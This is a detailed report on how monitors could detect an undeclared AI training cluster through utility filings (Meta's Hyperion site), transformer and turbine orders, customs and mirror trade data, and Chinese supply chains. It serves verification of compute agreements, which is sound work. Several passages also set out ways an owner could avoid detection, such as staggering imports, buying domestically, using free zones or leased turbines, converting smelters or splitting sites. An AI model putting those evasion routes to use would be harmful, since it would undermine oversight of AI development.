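Entergy tried to keep the customer secret. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* describes hundreds of pages of redacted documents about an unnamed company. In April 2025, the expected load was still redacted in the public version of *Direct Testimony* (Kunkel, 2025), by an energy consultant who appeared for consumer and environmental groups. But the three plants' combined capacity of 2,262 MW was public from the start. Meta has since told regulators that it may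 need 2.2 GW, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Anyone who assumed that Entergy was matching its plants to the customer would have arrived at nearly the same figure.

The application became public only 51 days before satellite images could have shown land being cleared. It was much more informative than the images, though, because cleared farmland could have become almost anything.

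The turbine orders would probably have given more warning, but their dates are not public. Kunkel had a payment schedule for the first two plants, and the public version of the testimony omits its details. Entergy's later purchases are also hard to connect to a site. In mid-2025, its chief executive, Drew Marsh, told investors about an exclusivity agreement covering 17 turbines and named three projects they were not for (MarketBeat, *Entergy Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Some may be for the seven additional Hyperion plants that *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) reported about eight months later, but an outsider could not have made that connection from the transcript in 2025.

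The expansion also appeared in land records. Hazelwood (2026), in *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center*, found that a state senator and his partners had sold Entergy hundreds of acres for a gas plant in February 2026, the month before Meta and Entergy announced the seven plants. But Hazelwood published the finding in May, two months after the announcement, so it gave no advance warning. The plants were still awaiting approval in September, when Mckendry (2026), in *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout*, reported that the first of two remaining hearings would open on October 7.

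Entergy built an early 10 MW connection for construction equipment, but Epoch AI still put the site's IT load at zero on November 27, 2026. The main electricity contract could start on December 1 at the earliest, and only if the first phase of a new substation was ready, so the first large supply would come at least 25 months after the application. Epoch AI expects the first 1,117 MW of IT load by the end of 2028, 50 months after the application, when the two nearby gas plants are due.

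The first three buildings took at most 21 months from land clearing to completion, close to the two years in the reference timeline. They were standing in September but had no computers running, so the power supply seems to determine when the site is finished, although the chips might also have been unavailable.

Hyperion is a favourable case for a monitor because a regulated utility had to explain its plans in public. Even there, Entergy skipped the usual bidding process, which would have been another source of information. Its vice president of regulatory affairs, Larry Hand, told regulators that "we needed to move fast" to win Meta's business. xAI moved much faster in Memphis, where it used an existing factory and mobile generators to start running Colossus within about three months of the public announcement.

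### How much warning to count on

The warning time for the reference cluster depends on how the owner gets the main transformers and how soon a monitor can connect them to a site. The delays of one month and one year are illustrative:

| Source of the transformers | Order to first run | Warning if the monitor learns after 1 month | Warning if the monitor learns after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
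| New, at the average American wait | 33 months | 32 months | 21 months |
| New, from a maker that delivers in a year | 16 months | 15 months | 4 months |
| A utility's stock | 4 months | 3 months | None |

A monitor should not rely on the 32 months of warning in the top row, because that figure is based on the average wait for ordinary American buyers, many of whom use lists of approved manufacturers. The owner of an undeclared cluster would look for the quickest supplier. About 15 months is a more reasonable figure for an owner who buys new equipment, but it depends on the quick suppliers reporting their orders, with reliable addresses, within a month. If a government already has suitable transformers in stock, there could be three months of warning or none.

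If the owner also has to construct a building, satellite images may give earlier warning than the transformer purchase. Construction takes about 24 months, so an owner whose supplier delivers in a year would order the transformers eight months after work began. A prompt report of the purchase would then mainly help a monitor decide which of many construction sites to examine. If the owner uses an existing factory, there may be little new construction to photograph, and the purchase could give the earlier warning.

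The address check in the earlier transformer example produced about 100 leads a year, or two a week. With 15 months' warning, a monitor could buy an image of every address, wait for a CDU order or new construction to strengthen the best leads, and still have time to arrange inspections. With only three months, inspectors would have to follow up each lead almost as soon as it arrived.

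## Customs and trade statistics

If the owner buys transformers abroad, customs officers record them at the border, but the statistics take time to appear. On April 28, 2026, January was still the latest month on Base's *HTS 8504.23.00*, a web page that compiles American trade data. In the timeline for the reference cluster, the main transformers arrive four months before the first training run, so a monitor who relied on this page might learn of them only about a month before the run. But trade data are cheap, and a monitor can get them without the manufacturer's help.

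### Totals and shipment records

An importer declares each shipment's product code, value, weight and country of origin. Statistical offices add up these declarations by month, code and partner country, and the totals do not include buyers' names. Most countries send their totals to the United Nations, which publishes them in a database called UN Comtrade.

The first six digits of a product's customs code, known as the HS code, mean the same thing in every country, and countries can add more digits. The cluster's main transformers fall under HS 850423, which covers transformers above 10 MVA that are filled with liquid, usually oil. American import figures split this code at 60 and 100 MVA, so they would separate the cluster's 150 MVA units from smaller ones. International figures, which use only the six shared digits, would not.

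Shipment records are much more detailed than trade statistics. A bill of lading for sea cargo usually lists the sender, receiver, ports, weight and a short description of the goods. The United States releases this information for cargo that arrives by sea, and companies such as ImportGenius and Panjiva sell it in searchable form. Some countries, including Chile, Colombia and Peru, release individual customs declarations. China and most European countries publish only totals.

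### What the codes mix together

| Equipment | HS code | What else the code covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main transformers | 8504.23 | Transformers for grids, power stations and factories |
| Small liquid-filled transformers (0.65 to 10 MVA) | 8504.22 | Transformers for local grids and factories |
| Gas turbines above 5 MW | 8411.82 | Turbines that drive pipeline compressors |
| Diesel generating sets above 375 kVA | 8502.13 | Sets for hospitals, mines and ships |
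| Gas-engine generating sets | 8502.20 | Portable petrol generators |
| Turbine generating sets | 8502.39 | Steam and hydroelectric sets |
| Breakers of 72.5 kV and above | 8535.29 | Breakers for grid substations |
| Switchgear panels above 1,000 volts | 8537.20 | Panels for factories and solar farms |
| Chillers | 8418.69 | Ice makers and other refrigeration machines |
| Heat exchangers | 8419.50 | Heat exchangers for ships, refineries and food plants |

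Nearly everything recorded under the transformer and breaker codes is the same kind of machine, but the cooling codes are much more mixed. Coolant distribution units (CDUs), the best evidence of computing among these purchases, have no code of their own. An importer might declare one as a heat exchanger or as a computer part, and either way the statistics would not separate it from other goods. Gas turbines are split between two codes, because one that arrives coupled to its generator counts as a generating set.

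Studies of the AI boom often use broader categories. News reports in 2026 said the US imported $653 billion of data center equipment in 2025. The figure comes from *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a lobby group for domestic producers that wants more support for American factories. The total covers nine product categories. Computing hardware, including networking and cooling equipment, accounts for nearly $580 billion, and transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries make up the rest.

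The study measures imports of the types of goods that data centers use, so its totals are much larger than what data centers bought. For transformers, it counts all of heading 8504, which also includes phone chargers and computer power supplies. Imports under that heading were $35.4 billion in 2025. Base gives $322.7 million for large transformers in January 2026, or about $3.9 billion a year at that rate, so large transformers are probably only about a tenth of the heading. The battery category also includes batteries for electric cars.

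In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to sort ten-digit US trade codes by their relevance to AI. Goods under the AI-related codes made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and imports of them had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports grew by 3%. According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), computing hardware is about half of the AI-related total, and the rest is electrical, networking and cooling equipment. These figures are good evidence that the data center construction boom shows up in trade data. But they don't show how much of the equipment went to data centers, because the code for large transformers, for example, also covers those that supply towns.

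### The cluster's transformers beside a country's imports

Christoffersen's data show that average prices for imported transformers rose by 41% between 2020 and mid-2024, so it makes sense to value the cluster's order near the top of recent European prices:

450 MVA × $30,000 to $35,000 = $13.5 million to $15.75 million

The table compares this with imports under HS 850423:

| Importer and period | Imports in a month | The cluster's order |
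| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, January 2026 | $322.7 million | 4% to 5% of the month |
| Mexico, September 2025 | $18.8 million | 72% to 84% of the month |
| Mexico, average month in 2024 | $9.8 million | 1.4 to 1.6 times the month |
| Ireland, average month in 2019 | $1.3 million | 10 to 12 times the month |

The Mexican figures come from the Ministry of Economy's *Liquid Dielectric Transformers, Power> 10,000 Kva*, and the Irish figure comes from a trade data page titled *Ireland*.

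The cluster's order would not stand out from ordinary variation in US import figures. *850423 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)*, a page on the trade-data website OEC, shows US imports rising by $655 million between 2022 and 2023. That is an average of $55 million more per month, about four times the cluster's order. Compilers also disagree on the totals. OEC's figures imply US imports of about $1.26 billion in 2022, but the Mexican ministry's page gives $1.02 billion, a difference equal to the price of the main transformers for about 15 reference clusters.

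In Ireland, the order would have about equalled a year's imports, although this comparison slightly exaggerates its size because prices were lower in 2019. An order that large would be obvious in the data, but small countries' imports are uneven anyway. One ordinary 150 MVA transformer costs about $5 million, nearly four average months of Irish imports. A jump in the figures would therefore show only that somebody had bought a few transformers, which happens whenever a small country builds a major substation.

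Transformer imports can swing widely from month to month. Transformer Technology reports that Ukraine imported $55.2 million of transformers and related parts in April 2025, down 22.3% from March. The drop of almost $16 million matches the full value of the cluster's order. Ukraine was repairing a bombed grid at the time.

An owner can also weaken the signal by importing the three transformers in different months. In Mexico, each would then raise that month's imports by about half of the monthly average, which is much less than the difference between the two Mexican rows in the table.

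If the owner bought a full set of 84 backup generators, they would be easier to see than the transformers because they would cost eight or nine times as much. But the baseline for generators is changing quickly. *Exports of China's power generators up* (Zhong, 2026) reports that China's exports of large diesel sets rose by 132% in the first two months of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

### Working through an analysis

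Mexico's figures can show how an analysis would go, although nothing suggests that Mexico has an undeclared cluster. The analyst starts with a baseline, the imports to expect in an ordinary month. A good baseline would use several years of monthly data, but the 2024 average is enough for an illustration. The excess in September 2025 was:

$18.8 million − $9.8 million = $9.0 million

That would buy about two of the cluster's three transformers.

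Some of the excess may come from higher prices. Pan (2026) reports in *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* that the value of China's transformer exports rose by 36% in 2025, while the average unit price rose by about a third. The number of units therefore rose by only about 2%. Weight in the customs data is a useful check, because a heavier total means more or bigger transformers, whatever the price.

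The analyst then subtracts deliveries to known projects, such as substations, wind farms and factories. Suppose a grid company's contract accounts for $6 million of the $9 million. The remaining $3 million would not buy one 150 MVA transformer, so the analyst could reasonably stop there. This step is difficult because companies rarely publish the price and the month of delivery. It is the accounting problem described earlier, but somewhat easier because it covers one country and one month.

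If a large excess remains, the analyst can compare Mexico's figures with those of its suppliers. China, Spain, France, Italy and the United States supplied about two-thirds of its imports under this code in 2024, so five comparisons would cover most of the trade. It is worth searching shipment records for a buyer's name only after making these comparisons.

### When two countries' figures disagree

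One country's exports should appear in another country's imports, and mirror statistics compare the two. Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier (2023), in *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations*, explain how customs officers use them to find fraud:

mirror gap = M − X

*M* is the value the importing country recorded, minus freight and insurance, and *X* is the value the exporting country recorded. Suppose China reports selling $15 million of large transformers to Mexico, and Mexico reports importing $10.8 million, including $0.8 million for freight and insurance. The gap, *M* − *X*, is $10 million − $15 million = −$5 million, about the price of one of the cluster's transformers.

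Geourjon and colleagues also recommend looking for "lost exports", which have no matching import, and "orphan imports", which have no matching export. Lost exports matter most here because a government can leave a transformer out of its own import statistics but cannot change the exporting country's statistics.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, but OEC shows Russian imports of large transformers rising by $294 million in 2023, to $312 million. OEC presumably derived these figures from other countries' export data. The increase would pay for the main transformers of about 20 reference clusters. Some of it may reflect gaps in the 2022 figures, and the data do not include the transformers' intended use.

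Mirror gaps have worked as leads for customs officers. Geourjon and colleagues mention one administration in which audits prompted by mirror gaps produced 15% of the duties and taxes it recovered after goods had cleared customs. But those officers could demand the importer's documents. The authors stress that a gap does not necessarily indicate fraud, and there are many innocent causes:

- **Freight and insurance.** Import values usually include them and export values usually don't, so the raw gap is positive even when both sides are honest.
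- **Timing.** A transformer that leaves Shanghai in December may arrive in January. UN Comtrade's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) lists shipping time among the valid reasons for a mismatch. Adding up several months removes most of this effect.
- **Re-exports.** If a Chinese transformer passes through the Netherlands, China may record a sale to the Netherlands while the final buyer records an import from China. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) calls re-exports one of the most important and least understood causes of mismatches.
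- **Free zones.** Some countries leave out goods that enter a free zone or a bonded warehouse until they clear customs. A cluster built inside such a zone might never appear in the import figures.
- **Suppressed data.** The British government's *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries* explains that Britain hides trade figures if it grants a request to do so.
- **Leasing.** The same guidance excludes goods on hire for less than two years. A fleet of rented gas turbines could therefore enter Britain legally without being in its trade statistics.

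Very large gaps can appear in trade statistics when countries classify the same goods under different codes. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) compares American and Taiwanese figures for three codes that cover servers, graphics cards and their parts. Both countries reported about $13 billion of trade across the three codes in July 2025, but the United States put most of it under one code, while Taiwan reported more than the United States did under each of the other two. An analyst who compared the codes one at a time would have found gaps of billions of dollars.

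This complicates the advice from Geourjon and colleagues, who recommend working at the finest level of detail because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in a broad category. Both points are right, so an analyst should look for gaps code by code, then check whether a neighbouring code has the opposite gap.

Normal error in the trade statistics could also hide one of the cluster's three 150 MVA transformers, but not all three. *Bilateral trade asymmetries*, a study of Asia-Pacific countries, cites a rule of thumb that data are accurate enough if the differences are no more than 20%. Mexico imported $28.9 million of large transformers from China in 2024, so a difference of up to $5.8 million would be within that limit, which is enough to cover one transformer.

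### Rerouted equipment

Trade data can also suggest that goods are travelling through a third country. The Coalition for a Prosperous America found that China's transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, while American imports from Vietnam grew by about the same amount. It suspects that Chinese transformers are passing through Vietnam to avoid American tariffs.

The match is suggestive but weak, because the study again uses the whole of heading 8504. Some Vietnamese electronics factories could be importing Chinese power supplies for their own products while others export more to the United States. The study's switchgear result is more convincing because it shows that very little of the switchgear Mexico shipped to the United States can have been finished Chinese equipment. Those shipments totaled $41.5 billion over the period, while Mexico imported only $0.46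 billion of switchgear from China. A monitor could use the same test to discard false leads.

### Finding the buyer

Shipment records can help identify the companies behind a country's excess imports. In OEC's count of electrical transformer shipments to the United States in 2023, the leading companies include ABB Motors and Mechanical with 377, Cloud Network Technology with 294, and Tesla with 264. Cloud Network Technology belongs to the server assembler Foxconn, and many of its shipments were probably power supplies, since OEC's category is as broad as heading 8504, which includes them. A search for the cluster's transformers would therefore also have to use weight, because few other goods under that heading weigh over 100 tons in a single piece.

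The named receiver may be a freight company or a trading firm, and American rules let companies ask customs to withhold their names. The American records also leave out goods that arrive by truck or train, a serious gap for this equipment because Mexico is the biggest foreign supplier under the heading, with $6.3 billion in 2025.

A government can get better data by questioning importers directly. The US International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024) based its import data on questionnaires from 12 importers. The commission estimated that these companies accounted for virtually all imports from South Korea and a large majority of those from elsewhere. A monitor with the same powers would need to question only about a dozen companies, although it would miss a new importer set up to supply an undeclared cluster. The public version of the review omits the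 companies' confidential data.

### Transformers that never cross a border

The main weakness of trade data is that most large transformers stay in the country where they are made. Christoffersen compared demand estimates with UN Comtrade figures for HS 850423 and found that international trade met only about 13% of world demand in 2023. Similarly, OEC puts world trade under the code at $6.56 billion in 2023, which is 12% of Christoffersen's estimate of the 2025 market.

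If owners of undeclared clusters bought transformers the way other buyers do, even a perfect analysis of trade data would miss about 87% of the capacity they bought. Owners who knew that monitors watched imports would have another reason to buy domestically.

The share of transformer purchases that appears in import data varies greatly by country. Transformers Magazine's *US Faces 30 % transformer shortfall in 2025* reports Wood Mackenzie's projection that imports would cover 80% of American demand for power transformers. Trade data therefore cover most American purchases, but the total is so large that one cluster's order would not stand out. Mexico exported $747 million of large transformers in 2024, more than six times what it imported, so a cluster owner there could buy from a local factory without affecting the import figures. The method works best for a small country with no large transformer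 factory.

A local transformer factory may still need foreign parts. EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* reports that American imports of transformer cores passed $40 million a month in 2025, up from $10 million in 2018. The importer of a core is usually a manufacturer, so the record doesn't identify the final buyer. An owner could also import the core and windings as parts and have a local company fit them into a tank. USITC's review counts such incomplete units as large transformers, but they may appear under a different code in ordinary statistics.

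### Why AI hardware is easier to follow

Trade data have revealed a great deal about AI hardware. De Soyres and colleagues found that world trade under their three codes reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. Taiwan's exports of these goods to the United States reached about 14% of its GDP in the second quarter. China's imports of them fell in the same quarter, when new restrictions on high-tech exports were in force.

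Shipment records have also exposed particular sales. In October 2024, Bloomberg used Indian trade records to report that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai had sent more than 1,000 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia in about five months. Each server of that model holds eight advanced NVIDIA chips. At roughly 10 kW each, the servers would make up an 11 MW site, about the size of one part of a divided cluster. Reporters could identify the chips because the records gave the server's model. A transformer's record might give its rating, but the rating would not connect it to AI.

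Chips also cost far more than transformers. The reference cluster's servers and networking equipment cost $5.2 billion, about 350 times as much as its main transformers. World trade under the three codes averaged about $45 billion a month in early 2025, so the cluster's servers would equal roughly 11% of a month's trade. This comparison is rough because some networking equipment falls under other codes. The trade total also counts some hardware twice, since Taiwan sends parts to Mexico for assembly and Mexico then ships servers to the United States.

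AI hardware is much more likely to cross a border than power and cooling equipment. The Coalition for a Prosperous America says that the United States imports over 95% of its servers. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A monitor who finds a suspicious trade flow can therefore trace it to a few suppliers.

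The United States has a specific ten-digit customs code for GPUs, but its import figures are misleading. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under the code were far below what NVIDIA's production would imply. They think this is probably because most GPUs arrive inside servers or on graphics cards, which have other codes.

Smugglers can also declare servers as something else or carry chips in small lots. Customs data missed this trade, which is much of the reason Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China has a wide range. A large transformer is harder to disguise, so an owner who wants to keep one out of the import figures is more likely to buy it domestically.

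## Domestic and reused equipment, with China as the main case

China makes nearly all the heavy electrical equipment it needs, so an undeclared cluster there might never appear in trade data. A foreign monitor would have to rely on Chinese records or on evidence from the site. In China or elsewhere, an owner who already has a factory or smelter with its own transformers and grid connection might need to buy little electrical equipment.

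### How much of the world's capacity is in China

Published estimates of China's share of transformer capacity differ by a factor of two. Christoffersen puts nearly 60% of the world's capacity above 10 MVA in Asia and half of that in China, which makes China's share about 30%. The China Daily article *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026) gives 60% and attributes the figure to the IEA without naming a report.

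The IEA figures closest to this one measure other things. The IEA's 2025 study of transmission grids puts China's share at a quarter of world trade in transformers above 10 MVA and a third of core steel production. The IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* (2026) gives China 60 to 85% of manufacturing capacity for clean energy technologies such as batteries and solar panels.

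The 60% figure seems more likely to have come from Chinese industry officials. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) attributes it to an official of the China Electricity Council, an industry body, and the council's secretary general repeats it in CCTV News' *占全球六成！我国变压器产能全球第一* (2026). Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026) quotes a different industry federation, which puts the share at "more than half".

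The two estimates can both be right if the officials counted transformers of every size. CGTN reports that China has about 3,000 transformer companies, whereas Christoffersen found 196 manufacturers worldwide of units above 10 MVA. Most of the transformers China exports are also small. Pan gives their average price as $28,200, which would buy less than 1.5 MVA at Christoffersen's average price for large units.

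A 60% share is hard to believe for large transformers. Rystad Energy puts world capacity at 4,700 GVA a year, so 60% would be 2,820 GVA. That is more than Christoffersen's estimate of world demand for 2025, and buyers would be unlikely to face a shortage if one country could supply them all.

But 30% may be a little low. TBEA, which is based in Xinjiang, made over 500 GVA, according to its annual report, *特变电工股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026). The state-owned China XD made 234 GVA, according to its *中国西电电气股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026). Together they made about 734 GVA, or 52% of the 1,410 GVA that a 30% share would give the whole country. Both companies also make transformers below 10 MVA, so the comparison is rough. About 30% or somewhat more is reasonable for the type of main transformer that the reference cluster needs, and 60% may be fair for its 105 small transformers.

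With either share, the cluster's order is tiny. TBEA makes 450 MVA of transformers, the cluster's three main units, in about eight hours.

### What China can make itself

| Equipment | Chinese makers | Scale | Largest units | What may still come from abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers | TBEA, China XD | 734 GVA from these two in 2025 | 750 MVA, for a direct-current line | Wood pulp for insulation at the highest voltages |
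| High-voltage switchgear | China XD, Sieyuan | 15,003 units from China XD in 2025 | Equipment for 1,000 kV lines | Some chips and insulating materials |
| Gas turbines | Dongfang, Shanghai Electric, Harbin | Probably a small part of the world's 50 to 60 GW a year | 50 MW in service and a 300 MW prototype, both of Chinese design | Designs and hot parts for the largest models |
| Engines | Weichai | Enough for large exports | At least 2.8 MW | Possibly fuel injection and controls |
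| Batteries | CATL, BYD | About 80% of world capacity | Containers of about 9 MWh | Very little |
| Chillers and CDUs | Gree, Midea, Envicool | Enough for a large home market | Chillers above 3.5 MW | Possibly some compressors and bearings |

The gaps in China's supply of transformers and switchgear are at voltages the reference cluster does not need. Liao, in *Inside China's Transformer Export Boom*, cites a People's Daily report that Chinese makers still need a breakthrough in the wood pulp for the insulating board in ultra-high-voltage transformers. The cluster would probably connect at 220 kV, a standard voltage on Chinese grids. Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Power Equipment Gains Global Traction* (2026) describes a domestic supply chain from copper and core steel to insulating board and finished transformers, and China XD is also investing in its own insulating paper and board.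 Tracking imported pulp would therefore reveal little about a 220 kV order.

*2026年电气设备行业展望* (Cheng, 2026), a credit analyst's survey of the industry, similarly finds that capacity is ample overall and short only for the most advanced products. Manufacturers still have long order books, and the Henan government's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026) mentions data center orders that run through 2027. But Liao reports that some makers in Changzhou deliver in a few months, while foreign competitors can take 24 months.

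China XD also had 11.8 GVA of transformers in stock at the end of 2025, equal in capacity to the main transformers of 26 reference clusters. Most of this stock was presumably meant for particular customers, because large units are custom-built. TBEA, for example, makes nearly everything to order and stocks only some standard products.

Battery orders would be even less useful to a monitor. The 80% figure is from the IEA, as cited in pv magazine's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026), and covers the whole lithium-ion supply chain. In 2024, the world's factories could make more than three times as many battery cells as buyers needed, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*.

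One company can sometimes supply most of a site's electrical equipment. TBEA makes transformers, switchgear and cables, and also owns coal mines, an aluminum business and 5,040 MW of coal-fired power stations. Nothing suggests it has an undeclared cluster. But if a group like this equipped a site of its own, the transformers could pass from one subsidiary to another without a tender or an outside buyer, so a monitor would need the group's internal delivery records.

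### Why weakness in gas turbines matters little

Large gas turbines are the clearest gap in China's heavy electrical industry. Dongfang's 50 MW turbine entered commercial service in 2023, and Chinese engineers first fired a 300 MW prototype in 2024. Chinese manufacturers have relied on partnerships with Mitsubishi, Siemens, GE and Ansaldo for the most efficient large models. Foreign-designed turbines would also take time to get. Soochow Securities (2026), a Chinese broker, estimates that worldwide orders exceeded 90 GW in 2025, while factories could make only 50 to 60 GW.

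A foreign partner would probably know about a Chinese order for one of these machines, which would help a monitor if the owner needed one. But a cluster in China can usually take its power from the grid. The country had 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, according to industry figures that TBEA quotes. It used 10,368 TWh of electricity that year, 5% more than in 2024, as China Information News (2026) reports. The reference cluster would use:

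250 MW × 8,760 hours = about 2.2 TWh a year, or 0.02% of China's total

The growth in Chinese consumption in 2025 alone would have supplied about 225 such clusters.

Existing coal plants could supply a cluster too. In 2025 they generated the equivalent of 4,346 hours at full power, about half the year. At that rate, a 660 MW coal unit has an average of 330 MW to spare, more than the cluster's whole load. Part of that margin disappears when demand peaks and there is little wind or sun, and some provinces have had shortages. Sichuan cut power to factories in August 2022 after a drought reduced its hydropower. A training cluster could pause at such times.

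New grid connections are also quicker to build in China. The IEA estimates that an extra-high-voltage line takes 1.5 years there, compared with eight in Europe and the United States. American data center owners often buy generators because they cannot wait for the grid, but Chinese owners have less reason to. A monitor can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of a turbine order about whether China has an undeclared cluster.

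### What outsiders can still see

China's grid companies buy much of their equipment through public tenders. Manufacturers mention the important tenders from State Grid, which serves most of the country, in their annual reports. For example, China XD lists a contract worth 2.98 billion yuan (about $410 million) for ultra-high-voltage projects from State Grid's 64th tender of 2025. The cluster's main transformers would cost at most $16 million at European prices, or 4% of that contract, so a manufacturer would have no reason to list them separately.

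A tender notice would be more useful if it named the substation, because a monitor could then look for substations with more capacity than their areas seem to need. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster could buy the transformers outside the public tenders, or use a few from a large batch.

Listed companies' reports give precise totals. China XD's figures for 2025 allow a simple check:

12.46 GVA in stock + 234.10 made − 234.72 sold = 11.84 GVA left

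The total matches the closing stock that the company reports. It would still match if three of the transformers had gone to an undeclared cluster, because the company would have recorded them as sold. A monitor would need the customer list to find them, and companies publish little of it. China XD names two new customers among its five largest, one of them Egypt's electricity transmission company. TBEA gives only its top five customers' combined share of sales, 32%.

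The standard annual report also has a box for information withheld as a state or commercial secret, which China XD marked "not applicable". If a manufacturer reported withholding such information one year, a monitor would have a reason to ask questions, but a secret order could be too small to require separate disclosure.

Provincial approvals should be more revealing, because an official has to examine a particular project. China's 2023 rules on energy reviews required a separate energy-saving report for investment projects that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. The reference cluster would use over 400 times that much. But the rules exempted projects that involve state secrets, so a site without an approval could still be above the threshold.

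Another possible sign is a fall in exports, which might mean that manufacturers were keeping more equipment for use at home. So far, China's transformer exports have risen, by 36% in 2025 and by another 23% in the first ten months of 2026, according to CGTN and CCTV News. At China XD, foreign sales grew by 54% in 2025 while domestic sales barely changed.

A fall in Chinese exports of power equipment would be hard to interpret. In August 2026, President Trump ordered new restrictions on foreign equipment for the American grid and gave officials 120 days to write the detailed rules. China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers expect little effect. If exports did drop, though, trade policy would be a more obvious explanation than secret clusters. Demand within China is also rising for ordinary reasons. State Grid plans to invest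 about 4 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

Even a very large secret program might not stand out. Forty reference clusters, with a combined load of 10 GW, would need 18 GVA of main transformers, about 2.5% of what TBEA and China XD made in 2025. They would use less than 1% of China's electricity. Declared data centers also make such a program harder to notice. China XD quotes an official research institute's forecast that Chinese data centers will use 700 TWh in 2030, the same amount that 320 reference clusters would use in a year.

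Outsiders have lost access to some Chinese information. In 2023, the financial data provider Wind stopped giving some foreign clients company registration records, and China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. Local researchers may now face more risk if they collect tender notices for a foreign monitor. But the two manufacturers' reports for 2025 are still public and run to hundreds of pages, so a monitor can estimate how much equipment China makes far more easily than it can trace where the equipment went.

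### Equipment that is already in place

A monitor who watches new orders can also miss a cluster built on an old industrial site. Aluminum smelters use as much power as large data centers, and a closed smelter's grid connection is valuable. Bitcoin miners have moved into former Alcoa smelter sites at Massena, New York, and Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mining companies such as Core Scientific have since converted some of their own sites for AI.

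How much new equipment a conversion requires depends on what the site did before:

| Equipment | Closed aluminum smelter | Bitcoin mine | Working factory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid connection and main transformers | Often still there | There | There, but in use |
| Small transformers | Many supply direct current for smelting and may not suit servers | Many could stay | Some could stay |
| Backup generators | Few | Few or none | Enough for essential equipment |
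| Liquid cooling for AI racks | None | Rarely suitable | None |

A conversion could therefore eliminate the main transformer order, which comes earliest in the reference timeline, and the order for high-voltage breakers. The site would still need AI chips and a way to cool them. If the owner chose liquid-cooled racks, CDU orders would still be useful evidence, but they would give less warning because they come later.

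However, few sites have a large enough connection. Parshall estimates that about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw an average of 150 MW or more. They are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters, chlorine plants and chip factories, all in industries that keep extensive records.

Parshall counted these sites as possible hiding places for 20,000 H100 chips with a load of about 30 MW, assuming that extra load is noticeable if it exceeds a fifth of the host's own. By the same rule, the 250 MW reference cluster would need a host that draws at least 1,250 MW. Hardly any factory draws that much, so the cluster would have to replace most of a factory's production instead of running unnoticed alongside it.

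About half of these fifty sites generate their own power. Such a site could free up electricity for chips by selling less to the grid or making less of its product. Parshall points out that American grid operators meter those sales, and that a drop in production would appear in industry statistics. If the government itself were hiding the cluster, a monitor could not trust either record without visiting the site.

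Parshall's estimate leaves out cryptocurrency mines and closed plants. Adding the 137 American mining sites in the government's count brings the total to fewer than 200, and many of the mines are too small for the whole reference cluster. If closed plants added another fifty, a team that visited one site each working day could still see them all within a year, without needing to know what any site had bought.

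The list for China would be longer. Industry and construction used 6,637 TWh there in 2025, according to China Information News, while American industry uses roughly 1,000 TWh a year. If large sites are equally common relative to electricity use:

50 × 6,637 ÷ 1,000 = about 330 sites

This estimate is crude, and China may have more sites because it has so many large smelters. Its aluminum industry makes about 44 million tonnes a year, which takes roughly as much electricity as 270 reference clusters. But even 1,000 sites would be few enough to photograph regularly by satellite. Rows of new coolers outside the halls of a smelter that had stopped making aluminum would be a good reason to ask for a visit.

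The short list of possible hosts applies only to a cluster at a single site. If the owner split it across twenty sites with an IT load of 10 MW each (12.5 MW with cooling and losses), each site could use the existing transformers of a much smaller factory, and the number of possible hosts would rise sharply. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could hide a group of 2,048 H100 chips, which draws 3.3 MW. By the same one-fifth rule, between fifty and a thousand could hide 12.5 MW.

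### A state that has to import

A small Gulf or Asian state with no heavy electrical industry would be much more exposed to detection. It would have to import the reference cluster's three main transformers, and the order would be a noticeable share of its normal purchases. The supplier's sales staff would probably remember the customer too, since a China XD executive told CCTV News that a shipment of eight transformers was the company's largest export order of 2026 in Southeast Asia.

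The cluster would also be large relative to the national grid, adding 3% to peak demand in a country that peaks at 8 GW, about as much as Singapore. A government might be able to hide that from the public, but its grid planners would have to plan for the extra demand. In a Gulf state that relies on gas-fired power stations, this could mean ordering a turbine from one of the three big makers, which a Chinese owner would rarely need to do.

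The Gulf's climate also makes cooling equipment easier to notice. A cluster there would need chillers for the hottest afternoons or a supply of cooler seawater, while one in northern China might need neither.

The exporters would hold most of the useful records. According to the IEA, China, South Korea, Türkiye and Italy accounted for half of world trade in large transformers in 2023. If all four agreed to report sales to a country under suspicion, its government would have fewer places to buy them secretly. But if China refused, a monitor might see only the monthly total of Chinese exports to that country. Latin America gets nearly two-thirds of its imported power transformers from China.

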